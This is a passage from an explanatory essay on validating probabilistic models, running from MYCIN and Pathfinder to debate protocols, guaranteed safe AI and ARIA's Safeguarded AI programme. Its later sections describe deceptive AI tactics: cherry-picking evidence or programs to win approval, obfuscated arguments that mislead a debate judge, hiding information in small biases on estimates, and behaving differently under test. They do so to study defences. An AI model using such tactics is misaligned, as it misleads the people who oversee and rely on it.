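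Doctors had to fill in a form with defined terms to use the program, and the form itself accounted for some of the benefit. In part of the trial, forms alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with computers raised it to 64.8%. Where doctors also received feedback on their performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, Sutton (1989) credited forms and feedback with much of the improvement and recommended concentrating on them instead of the computer. Adams and colleagues estimated that forms and computers had contributed about equally.

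Doctors never used the program widely. It took about five minutes per patient, and they often saw no need for it. Hasman cites a study of fractures in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, although fewer than 60% were correct. Newer assistants may fit into consultations better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without an AI assistant and 75% with one. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of stated probabilities.

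### MYCIN and certainty factors

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used hundreds of rules from specialists, each with a number called a certainty factor. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside experts, who didn't know that one prescriber was a program, judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 62.5% for the best of them.

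Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two. The test also did not show whether the certainty factors were accurate, because a prescription can cover every likely microbe even if the program's estimates of how likely each one is are badly wrong.

The certainty factors did have serious faults. A certainty factor expresses how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two positive factors *x* and *y* support the same hypothesis, MYCIN's rule combines them into *x* + *y* − *xy*. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates this with Mr Holmes, who gets calls from two neighbours about his burglar alarm. The calls support the hypothesis that the alarm went off, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 that combine to 0.95.

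Heckerman showed that this rule amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. A ratio λ above 1 corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/λ. The factors 0.5 and 0.9 therefore correspond to ratios of 2 and 10, and 0.95 corresponds to their product, 20. Multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman illustrates a violation with radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. If each report has a factor of 0.9, three of them give 0.999, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The rule gives the same result even if all three repeat a single source, in which case the ratio should stay close to 10.

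Chains of rules cause another error. Suppose Mr Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news should make a burglary less likely, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. MYCIN's method instead multiplies the factors from newscast to earthquake (0.9998), from earthquake to alarm (0.95) and from alarm to burglary (0.99). The result is 0.94, so the method treats news of an earthquake as evidence of a burglary, as strong as the two neighbours' calls.

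Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) argued that practical applications rarely meet the assumptions behind certainty factors. The method also forced experts to judge how strongly a symptom points to a disease, although doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is also more stable, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

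MYCIN never entered routine medical use. Bayesian networks and ProbLog programs avoid both errors if the modeler includes the shared source or the second cause.

### Pathfinder

The developers of Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, compared two versions to measure what they gained by representing dependencies. The first version treated the features a pathologist might see under the microscope as independent given the disease, and the second was a Bayesian network that included the dependencies between them. The network covered more than 60 diseases and needed 74,854 probabilities. One expert supplied 13,736 of these, and software computed the rest from them. The first version took about 48 hours to build and the second about 85.

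Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to the expert. A less specialised pathologist entered the features. The researchers worked out which diagnosis would be best for the patient, given each version's probabilities and the harm each mistake would cause. The first version agreed with the expert in 47 cases and the second in 50.

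Three cases is a small difference, but an error could be lethal, for example if a doctor mistakes Hodgkin's disease for glandular fever. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore measured losses in micromorts, each equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The second version reduced the average loss by about 300 micromorts per case. Most of the reduction came from a few cases, and a statistical test gave an 8% probability that chance alone would produce a larger difference.

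The expert separately rated how well each version's probabilities matched his or her own beliefs. The second version scored much higher in 12 cases. Dependencies contributed to eight of these improvements, but in five the benefit was indirect, because the expert had given better probabilities for one feature when allowed to assume the value of another. For instance, it was easier to judge the colour of a cell's interior for a specified type of cell than to average over all types. Writing down a dependency can therefore improve the probabilities an expert provides as well as the way a program combines them.

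Feedback also helped. The expert had said that a certain cluster of cells never occurs in most of the diseases, but an earlier test of the first version contradicted this. After watching for these clusters in daily work for a year, the expert supplied better probabilities. However, the second version contained a new error because the team sometimes changed a probability from zero to a positive number and forgot to add the probabilities that depended on it.

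The study's main weakness is its standard of correctness. Heckerman and Nathwani compared Pathfinder's answers with the judgement of the expert who had supplied its probabilities, given the same list of features, rather than with the patients' actual diseases. They chose this standard because the other pathologist's mistakes in identifying features would have hidden the difference between the two versions. But the test could show only that Pathfinder reproduced one expert's reasoning, and could not detect cases where the program was better than the expert.

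### Extracted facts and disputed claims

Knowledge bases offer far more cases to score. In 2014, Google researchers described Knowledge Vault, which had collected 1.6 billion statements, such as a person's place of birth, largely from web pages. It gave each statement a probability, which was at least 0.9 for 271 million of them. To fit and test these probabilities, the researchers compared statements with Freebase, an existing database. If Freebase listed one birthplace for a person, they counted any other as false. Calibration in this sense means agreement with Freebase, including its errors, and doesn't cover people whom Freebase omits.

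DeepDive, a system from Stanford, extracted facts using weighted rules much like those of Markov logic. Its users compared the stated probabilities with labelled examples, looked for the causes of errors, changed the rules and ran the system again. A 2014 version for palaeontology performed about as well as human readers on many of the tasks in extracting fossil data from papers. Researchers now often use language models for this, which saves much of the work of writing rules, but they still need labelled examples to test calibration.

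Naser Ahmadi and colleagues applied a similar approach to checking claims in 2019. Their system finds rules in a knowledge base, for example that a person can't have died before their child was conceived, and gathers more evidence from web pages. It then converts the uncertain rules and facts into a probabilistic answer set program, which computes how likely the claim is and shows which rules and facts led to the result. In their experiments, the system labelled claims more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with. The claims were simple relations between named people, places and organisations, so the test largely avoided the problem of translating ordinary sentences.

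Scoring a system on the claims that journalists check is harder. Kekatos and colleagues note that fact-checking organisations use different verdict scales, from a six-point "Truth-O-Meter" to free text, with no agreed way to convert one into another. The organisations also revise published verdicts when new evidence appears. To test whether claims rated at 78% are true 78% of the time, evaluators first have to decide whether "mostly true" counts as true and which version of the verdict to use.

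### Courts and the origin of Covid-19

Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was right, so there is almost no record for testing a model of a criminal case. Some errors are still clear from the calculation itself. At the trial of Sally Clark in England in 1999, an expert witness put the chance of one unexplained infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent, but siblings share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because double infant murder is also extremely rare. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003.

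English judges had already objected to a more careful use of probability. In the rape trial of Denis Adams, the prosecution relied on a DNA match, and a defence expert showed the jury how to combine it with the other evidence using Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal said in 1996 that such formulas were inappropriate to the jury's task. Researchers have since built Bayesian networks of whole criminal cases, which display the dependencies between pieces of evidence. These networks can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but without known outcomes they can't show how often such assumptions lead to the right verdict.

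The debate over the origin of Covid-19 shows how far apart two explicit analyses of similar evidence can be. Rootclaim, a group that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, gave a laboratory leak a probability of 89%, according to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*. It offered to bet $100,000 on a debate, and Peter Miller accepted, arguing that the virus had spread naturally from animals. In 2024, two judges independently decided in Miller's favour. *Practically-A-Book Review*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Rootclaim's updated analysis nevertheless gave a leak an even higher probability than before. Forecasters with the Good Judgment Project, who studied the question separately, gave natural origin a probability of 75%.

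Much of the disagreement concerned the chance that an argument was itself mistaken. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the outbreak would first appear at the Huanan market, because about that share of Wuhan's residents worked there. Saar Wilf, Rootclaim's founder, believed he could have claimed a one-in-a-million chance that a distinctive feature of the virus, its furin cleavage site, had evolved naturally. He used 1 in 20 instead, to allow for errors in his model. If we start from even odds and consider only these two pieces of evidence, the treatment of such errors determines the answer:

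| Treatment of possible error | Factor for natural origin | Factor for a leak | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Wilf allows for it | 10,000 | 20 | 500 to 1 for natural origin |
| Neither side allows for it | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 for a leak |
| Both sides limit factors to 20 | 20 | 20 | even |

Wilf objected afterwards, in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides' numbers, they settled on something like an average, which favoured the side with more extreme figures. The judges said they had not based their verdicts solely on the calculations. One doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate, and the other wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

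Limiting every factor isn't a general solution. As Astral Codex Ten points out, someone who lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance, will conclude that it has only a 37% chance of rising. Multiplying many small probabilities can be equally misleading in the other direction. If engineers had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one odd feature for a virus and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing another, the chance of both is 1 in 200 only if the choices are independent, and a single research strategy might explain both. Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty such stages into an extremely small number, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later clarified that the slide was not meant seriously.

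A written program would have helped more than a certificate confirming each side's arithmetic, which was hardly in dispute. The program would have shown where the two sides' inputs differed and let the judges apply the same allowance for error to both. Nobody can score either analysis until the virus's origin is known.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system, such as an aircraft or an AI model, is safe enough to use. Engineers have proposed many ways to assign a number to each piece of evidence and compute confidence in the conclusion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals. They found that the evidence for a method was usually one example that gave a plausible result, and rarely an experiment or a comparison with past cases. They then constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible results, and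 concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

Suppose a method averages the confidence in ten pieces of evidence. If nine have a confidence of 0.99 and the tenth, a test of the emergency brake, has a confidence of 0, the average is 0.89. The argument depends on the brake working, so confidence in its conclusion should be close to 0. The calculation is correct, but the averaging rule doesn't match the structure of the argument. An author who used a logical language to state that safety requires all ten conditions would get the right answer.

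In 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in a safety case for advanced AI, which concerned the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt exposed weaknesses that they could then address. They also proposed having several language models estimate the confidence in each basic claim, compare their reasons and revise their estimates. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated.

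Aircraft components fail often enough in tests for engineers to estimate some of these numbers from observed failure rates. Catastrophic misalignment has no comparable record, although testers can measure parts of the risk, such as how often a monitor detects planted misbehaviour.

### Forecasting without a written model

Language models can also forecast directly, without writing a model that others can inspect. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, its organisers reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in that comparison (lower is better). A month later, AIA Forecaster's developers reported that it had matched superforecasters on the benchmark. Their system has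 language models search the news, combines several forecasts and corrects the result statistically. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market prices.

These results set a demanding standard for written models, and they probably understate what direct forecasting can achieve now, because language models have improved greatly since then. A certified program that gives worse probabilities than a direct answer is easier to check but less useful for making decisions.

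Few experiments compare explicit probabilistic models with direct judgements from the same language model. In OrLog, a written formula produced better rankings than direct judgement when the language model could read relevant text, and worse rankings when it couldn't. BIRD, which has a language model list the factors behind a decision and then computes a probability from them, agreed with human judgements more often than direct answers did. Better rankings and more agreement with people don't show that explicit models produce better calibrated forecasts of real events. A suitable experiment would give the same language model the same information about several hundred unresolved questions, ask for a direct forecast and a program in separate conversations, and score both once the outcomes are known.

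The recipient can also use each method to check the other. Suppose a program implies 78%, but a direct forecaster with a good record on similar questions gives 55%. The forecaster may have noticed something that the program leaves out, such as a strike at the port. The disagreement gives the recipient a reason to examine the program's inputs and rules before relying on its certificate, though it doesn't show which number is right.

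### What cheaper models would change

The more successful models dealt with narrow questions in a stable vocabulary, and their builders repeatedly compared them with outcomes or expert judgement. The abdominal pain program became less accurate when hospitals used its terms differently, and Hasman reports that attempts to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed. Pathfinder improved after tests exposed bad inputs. The models of Covid-19's origin had no series of similar outcomes to learn from. These are only a few cases, and the same conditions also make a model easy to score, so there may be good models of broader questions that no one can show to be good.

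An obvious reply is that these limits reflected the amount of expert labour the models required. Pathfinder's second version took 85 hours to build, whereas a language model has written probabilistic programs for almost 15,000 invented scenarios. A hospital could now have its own version of a diagnostic model, using its own terms and updated every week. A fact-checker could request ten programs for the same claim and see how much their answers differ. An AI system could also read a doctor's notes directly, eliminating the five minutes of data entry.

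This reply is right about the effort of writing models, but much of the work in Leeds went into the data. De Dombal's group collected patient records, tested whether different doctors interpreted each term the same way, and left out items on which doctors disagreed too much. A language model could help search old records, but it can't make doctors at two hospitals mean the same thing by "severe pain", and outcomes can't be recorded until they happen.

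Another drawback is that an ordinary mistake in a probabilistic program can produce a plausible but wrong answer without any error message, as *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) points out. One published analysis of gene activity, for example, confused differences between species with differences between batches of laboratory samples. Jarma, Dall and colleagues took 17 checks from a popular statistics textbook, which mostly relied on human judgement, and turned them into automatic tests, which they applied to 59 models. Fourteen of the tests could in principle pass or fail by chance on the same model, but most gave consistent results in practice.

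One test simulates data from known inputs and checks whether the program can recover them. Another checks whether variables that should be independent under the model's assumptions are independent in the data. A language model could write and run such tests for every program it produces, with little extra work. But a program can pass the first test even if its structure is wrong, because the simulated data have the same structure. The second test could expose a program that wrongly models two news reports as coming from separate feeds, but only if someone has recorded how often both reports were wrong together.

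## What a valid certificate guarantees and what it leaves out

An accepted certificate for the news example establishes only that, under the distribution semantics, this program and these inputs give the claim a probability of 0.776. That would be true even if the news agency didn't exist. People who hear of a "certified 78%" will usually take it to mean more, but anything more needs evidence that the certificate doesn't contain.

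### Stronger readings

| What a reader might conclude | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The program captures the original claim | Someone who knows the subject compares the two and tries out cases |
| The inputs are justified | The records behind each number, or the past accuracy of whoever estimated it |
| The program includes the relevant evidence | A search by someone other than the producer, with a list of everything it found |
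| The source is calibrated | The outcomes of many similar claims, selected before anyone knew the outcomes |
| Acting on the number is safe | The cost of each possible mistake, and the chance that the whole argument is wrong |

Missing evidence is easy to overlook because it doesn't make the certified number wrong. Suppose the agency has issued a correction, which is five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The claim's odds fall from 3.46 to 0.69, and its probability falls from 0.776 to 0.41. Each probability is correct given the evidence used to compute it, but nobody who knows about the correction should use 0.776. The checker can't detect the omission because the correction appears nowhere in the file.

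Calibration can hold even when the readings above it in the table fail. A source could write careless programs whose errors cancel out over many claims and still pass a forecast test of calibration. But a source's good record on deliveries is weak evidence for its claims about the news.

Even a fully justified probability of 78% doesn't settle what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A newspaper that loses nine times as much by printing a false story as by holding back a true one should print only stories that are more than 90% likely to be true. But a probability can be worth using without full justification. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts.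 They have no alternative when they must choose, because doing nothing is one of the options.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

For very small risks, a possible flaw in the argument can matter more than the certified number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

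P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a certificate puts a risk at one in a million. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1%. Then

P(X) = 10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.99 + 10<sup>−2</sup> × 0.01 ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>−4</sup>

This is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the certified figure. The second term accounts for 99% of it, so certifying a risk of one in a billion instead would barely change the total. Reducing the chance of a wrong model from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total to about one in 90,000.

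The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. If the news program has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the claim has a probability of 50% in that case, the answer falls only from 0.776 to 0.773. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

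Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds: those in the background theory, the model and the calculation. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the chances that each part is adequate. A certificate addresses only the calculation. Suppose the theory has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate and the model a 1% chance. They think a 0.1% chance of a mistake in a simple calculation is not unreasonable, partly because hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. With one such calculation, a certificate lowers the chance of a flaw from 1.2% to 1.1%. With a hundred in a row, it lowers the chance from 10.5% to 1.1%. Certificates are therefore most valuable for long calculations, but the remaining 1.1% is still far larger than a risk of one in a million.

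Two correct calculations can give a wrong result when combined. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program supplied values in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Certifying each program separately would not have revealed the mismatch.

Nobody knows exactly how often scientific arguments fail, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. This is a lower limit, since many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A reader can't adopt that number as their own probability, because the chance of an error in the argument is far greater.

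A producer can include the correction in the program:

```
0.01::flawed.
0.000001::accident_if_sound.
0.01::accident_if_flawed.
accident :- \+ flawed, accident_if_sound.
accident :- flawed, accident_if_flawed.
```

The sign `\+` means "not". A certificate for this program would give the risk as 1.01 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is more realistic than one in a million. But someone has to estimate the two new inputs, and the larger program can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, because that would take a further argument.

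A second, independent argument helps more. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and either one is enough to establish a risk of one in a million, both fail only once in 10,000 times. The overall risk is then about two in a million. If half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, the risk is about 50 in a million.

### A producer with an interest in the answer

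Ord and colleagues leave deliberate fraud aside. But a company that needs approval for a product, or an AI system that was rewarded in training for getting its claims accepted, can look for a model with flaws that support its claim. General error rates therefore understate the chance of a flaw in such cases.

Suppose twenty independent pieces of evidence bear on a claim. Ten double its odds and ten halve them, so a claim that starts at 50% stays there. A producer that submits only the ten favourable pieces gets odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, even though every likelihood ratio in the program is accurate and the calculation is correct. Listing one source several times, as in the Chernobyl example, inflates the odds in a similar way.

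The producer can also write many programs and submit only one. Suppose twenty reasonable programs give answers spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.90. Their average is 0.75, but the producer can get a valid certificate for 0.90 and never mention the other nineteen programs.

Having another AI system review the evidence may not help. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that true statements can be enough to mislead such systems. Human reviewers have a related weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge heard either a single adviser or two debaters defending opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser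 obscured the relevant evidence. A producer that submits a program and a certificate unopposed is in the same position as the single adviser.

### Limiting the producer's choices

One remedy is for the recipient to set the vocabulary before the producer starts work. The recipient lists the questions that the program must answer, gives each original source one name, and says where the inputs must come from. If the list has twenty questions and the program answers only ten, the recipient can see that it is incomplete. Two reports that rely on the same feed must refer to the same probabilistic fact, so the producer can count the feed twice only by misstating where a report came from, and somebody still has to check for such misstatements.

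A fixed list of statements can leave out something important that nobody foresaw, such as a strike at the port. The recipient could let the producer add statements if the producer also certifies the answer without them, so that anyone can see how much the additions changed the answer.

Another remedy is to ask someone with the opposite interest to build a rival model. In the example with twenty pieces of evidence, that person would supply the missing ten. Comparing the two programs would also show which inputs and rules account for the disagreement. The remedy works only if they have access to the evidence and are competent to use it.

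The recipient can also ask for an interval instead of a single number. Suppose it would accept any value within 0.05 of each stated input in the news example. Raising all three inputs to their upper limits gives 0.84, and lowering them all to their lower limits gives 0.71. If the producer has to certify both ends, it gains nothing by choosing favourable inputs within these limits, and a manager who acts on anything above 50% would make the same decision at either end. The recipient has to set the limits, and intervals around the inputs don't account for evidence missing from the program.

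### Debating individual estimates

Debate checks an AI system's claim by having an opponent challenge it. In the basic version, the system splits its claim into subclaims and the opponent chooses one to attack. They split that subclaim further, and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that at least one assertion is false. But neither can tell which, and the opponent will probably attack a true one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

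*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent, now called the estimator, give each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover, who made the original claim, then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it receives a reward proportional to the error. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, nobody knows which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so obfuscation earns the prover very little.

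An honest prover also needs a way to win, because the estimator could give low probabilities to true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest prover can win if the argument is stable and the prover can answer all its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε:

| Argument | ρ |
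|---|---|
| The feed is accurate and at least one of two faithful reports supports the claim | 2 |
| Two-thirds of studies support a drug, and a majority is enough | 4 |
| All ten safety conditions hold, and all ten are necessary | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support a drug, and a majority is enough | 50 |

If each study has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion in the last row could have a 50% chance of being wrong. The protocol rejects a true claim if every available argument for it is too unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safer choice, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

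The estimator's advantage is also limited, because its work is comparable to the prover's only if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on the work grows with 2<sup>3q</sup> for *q* subclaims, and for ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. An early version of the proof defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

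*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent can then win by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, or can choose a subclaim to debate in the next round. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of studies support a drug when in fact no majority does. At least a sixth of all the studies are then mislabelled as supportive, so a random pick from the two-thirds finds a mislabelled study with probability at least 1/4. If the same holds at each of three levels, the opponent follows a chain of false subclaims to the end with probability at least 1/64, and repeating the debate enough times makes detection almost certain.

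The earlier protocol guarantees that an honest estimator wins on average over many questions. The new guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgements only as answers to questions, and assumes nothing about their structure, can work with substantially fewer of them.

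Both protocols need a person to give reliable answers at the end. Debaters could establish that two news reports come from the same feed by tracing them to the same dispatch. They could also settle whether the feed was accurate in 80% of past cases, if records exist. But if the 80% figure is only somebody's impression of an unfamiliar source, there may be no final question a judge can answer.

A debater can also win honestly and still influence the judge beyond the question being debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a protocol in which one debater states a probability for each step of a computation and the other can challenge it. The judge penalises only errors above a certain size, so the first debater can shift many estimates slightly and still win. The pattern of shifts can convey information about a separate question that the judge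 never asked, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. To limit this, Holland and colleagues add a test for deviations that persist over several rounds. A recipient could use a similar test on a certified program. If twenty inputs are each slightly too favourable to the producer, chance is a poor explanation, even though any one of them could be an honest error.

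### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for certificates about the real world is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Weaker guarantees also count, such as an estimate that approaches a valid limit as computing power increases.

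The main argument for going beyond testing is that tests alone can't rule out failures that nobody has found. A system might even recognise a test and behave differently during it. One comparison is with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

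| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions remain implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against existing scientific models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
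| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A probabilistic program written by a language model could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly level 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This is a very strong form of the demand for complete evidence, and a verifier can't confirm that a model meets it.

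One answer Dalrymple and colleagues give to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Ord and colleagues recommend the same kind of correction. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, it lowers the guaranteed probability of safety to about 37%. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε.

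They also argue that an AI system could carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate models of the world were possible. But this doesn't show that people could read and audit such a model. A safety proof also has to cover every plan that could succeed, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. Their last and more convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets others see and dispute them.

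### Critics and replies

Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check software for NASA's Perseverance lander, but the checks did not rule out a defective transistor or a failed landing. The critics expect the same limitation for AI systems that interact with people, because nobody can simulate human bodies and minds in enough detail. They add that even a perfect simulator would have to start from data that nobody can collect.

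Supporters reply that a guarantee doesn't require an exact simulation. A model can allow for outcomes that could never happen, as long as it always includes the real one. For example, one might prove that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would require far less than simulating a whole body. Such a proof would cover only infection, however, and a DNA sequence can also do harm by coding for a toxin.

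A more modest version is to build DNA synthesis machines that provably make only sequences on an approved list. This is much easier to prove because it concerns the machine, but whoever compiles the list still has to get the biology right.

The critics' strongest point is that a cautious model may allow for so many possibilities that its guarantee is useless. To bound the harm that a chatbot's advice could do, a model would have to allow for almost any human reaction, and the upper limit on the probability of harm would be close to 1. Supporters largely concede that the method doesn't suit open-ended conversation and recommend using it in areas such as power grids and supply chains. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much guarantees in those areas would address the dangers that motivated the method. Critics complain that advocates call guarantees urgent because of general-purpose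 AI, but argue that they are feasible by citing narrow, well-understood systems.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI can make the method practical in time. Recent progress in finding proofs, such as the Lean-verified proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier, supports the advocates. It doesn't settle the matter, because the critics consider modelling and specification harder than proof.

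Finally, a recipient has to know that a proof is about the system they are dealing with. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell from the proof alone whether the company is running the model it describes. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular text could help. For a physical machine, somebody would have to inspect the hardware.

### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

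The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical safety guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

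ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of the programme's machine-learning research and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that Dalrymple expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

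ARIA's programme later dropped its second phase, on applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI had advanced faster than expected, which refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as a technical adviser, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

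As of early December 2026, the programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a call with a 31 October deadline that offered each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. Several theory projects have closed, but ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active teams working on quantitative logic, probabilistic models and certificates similar to the barrier certificates described earlier.

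Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is already a formal object, so the gap between a model and the software it describes is relatively small. For the same reason, success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can guarantee outcomes in the physical world. An earlier project, led by the start-up HASH, is closer to the factory example. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is letting existing projects of this kind run to their scheduled end.

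Ammann expects that, as AI systems produce more proofs, the trusted base will increasingly consist of specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as models of epidemics or the economy, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.
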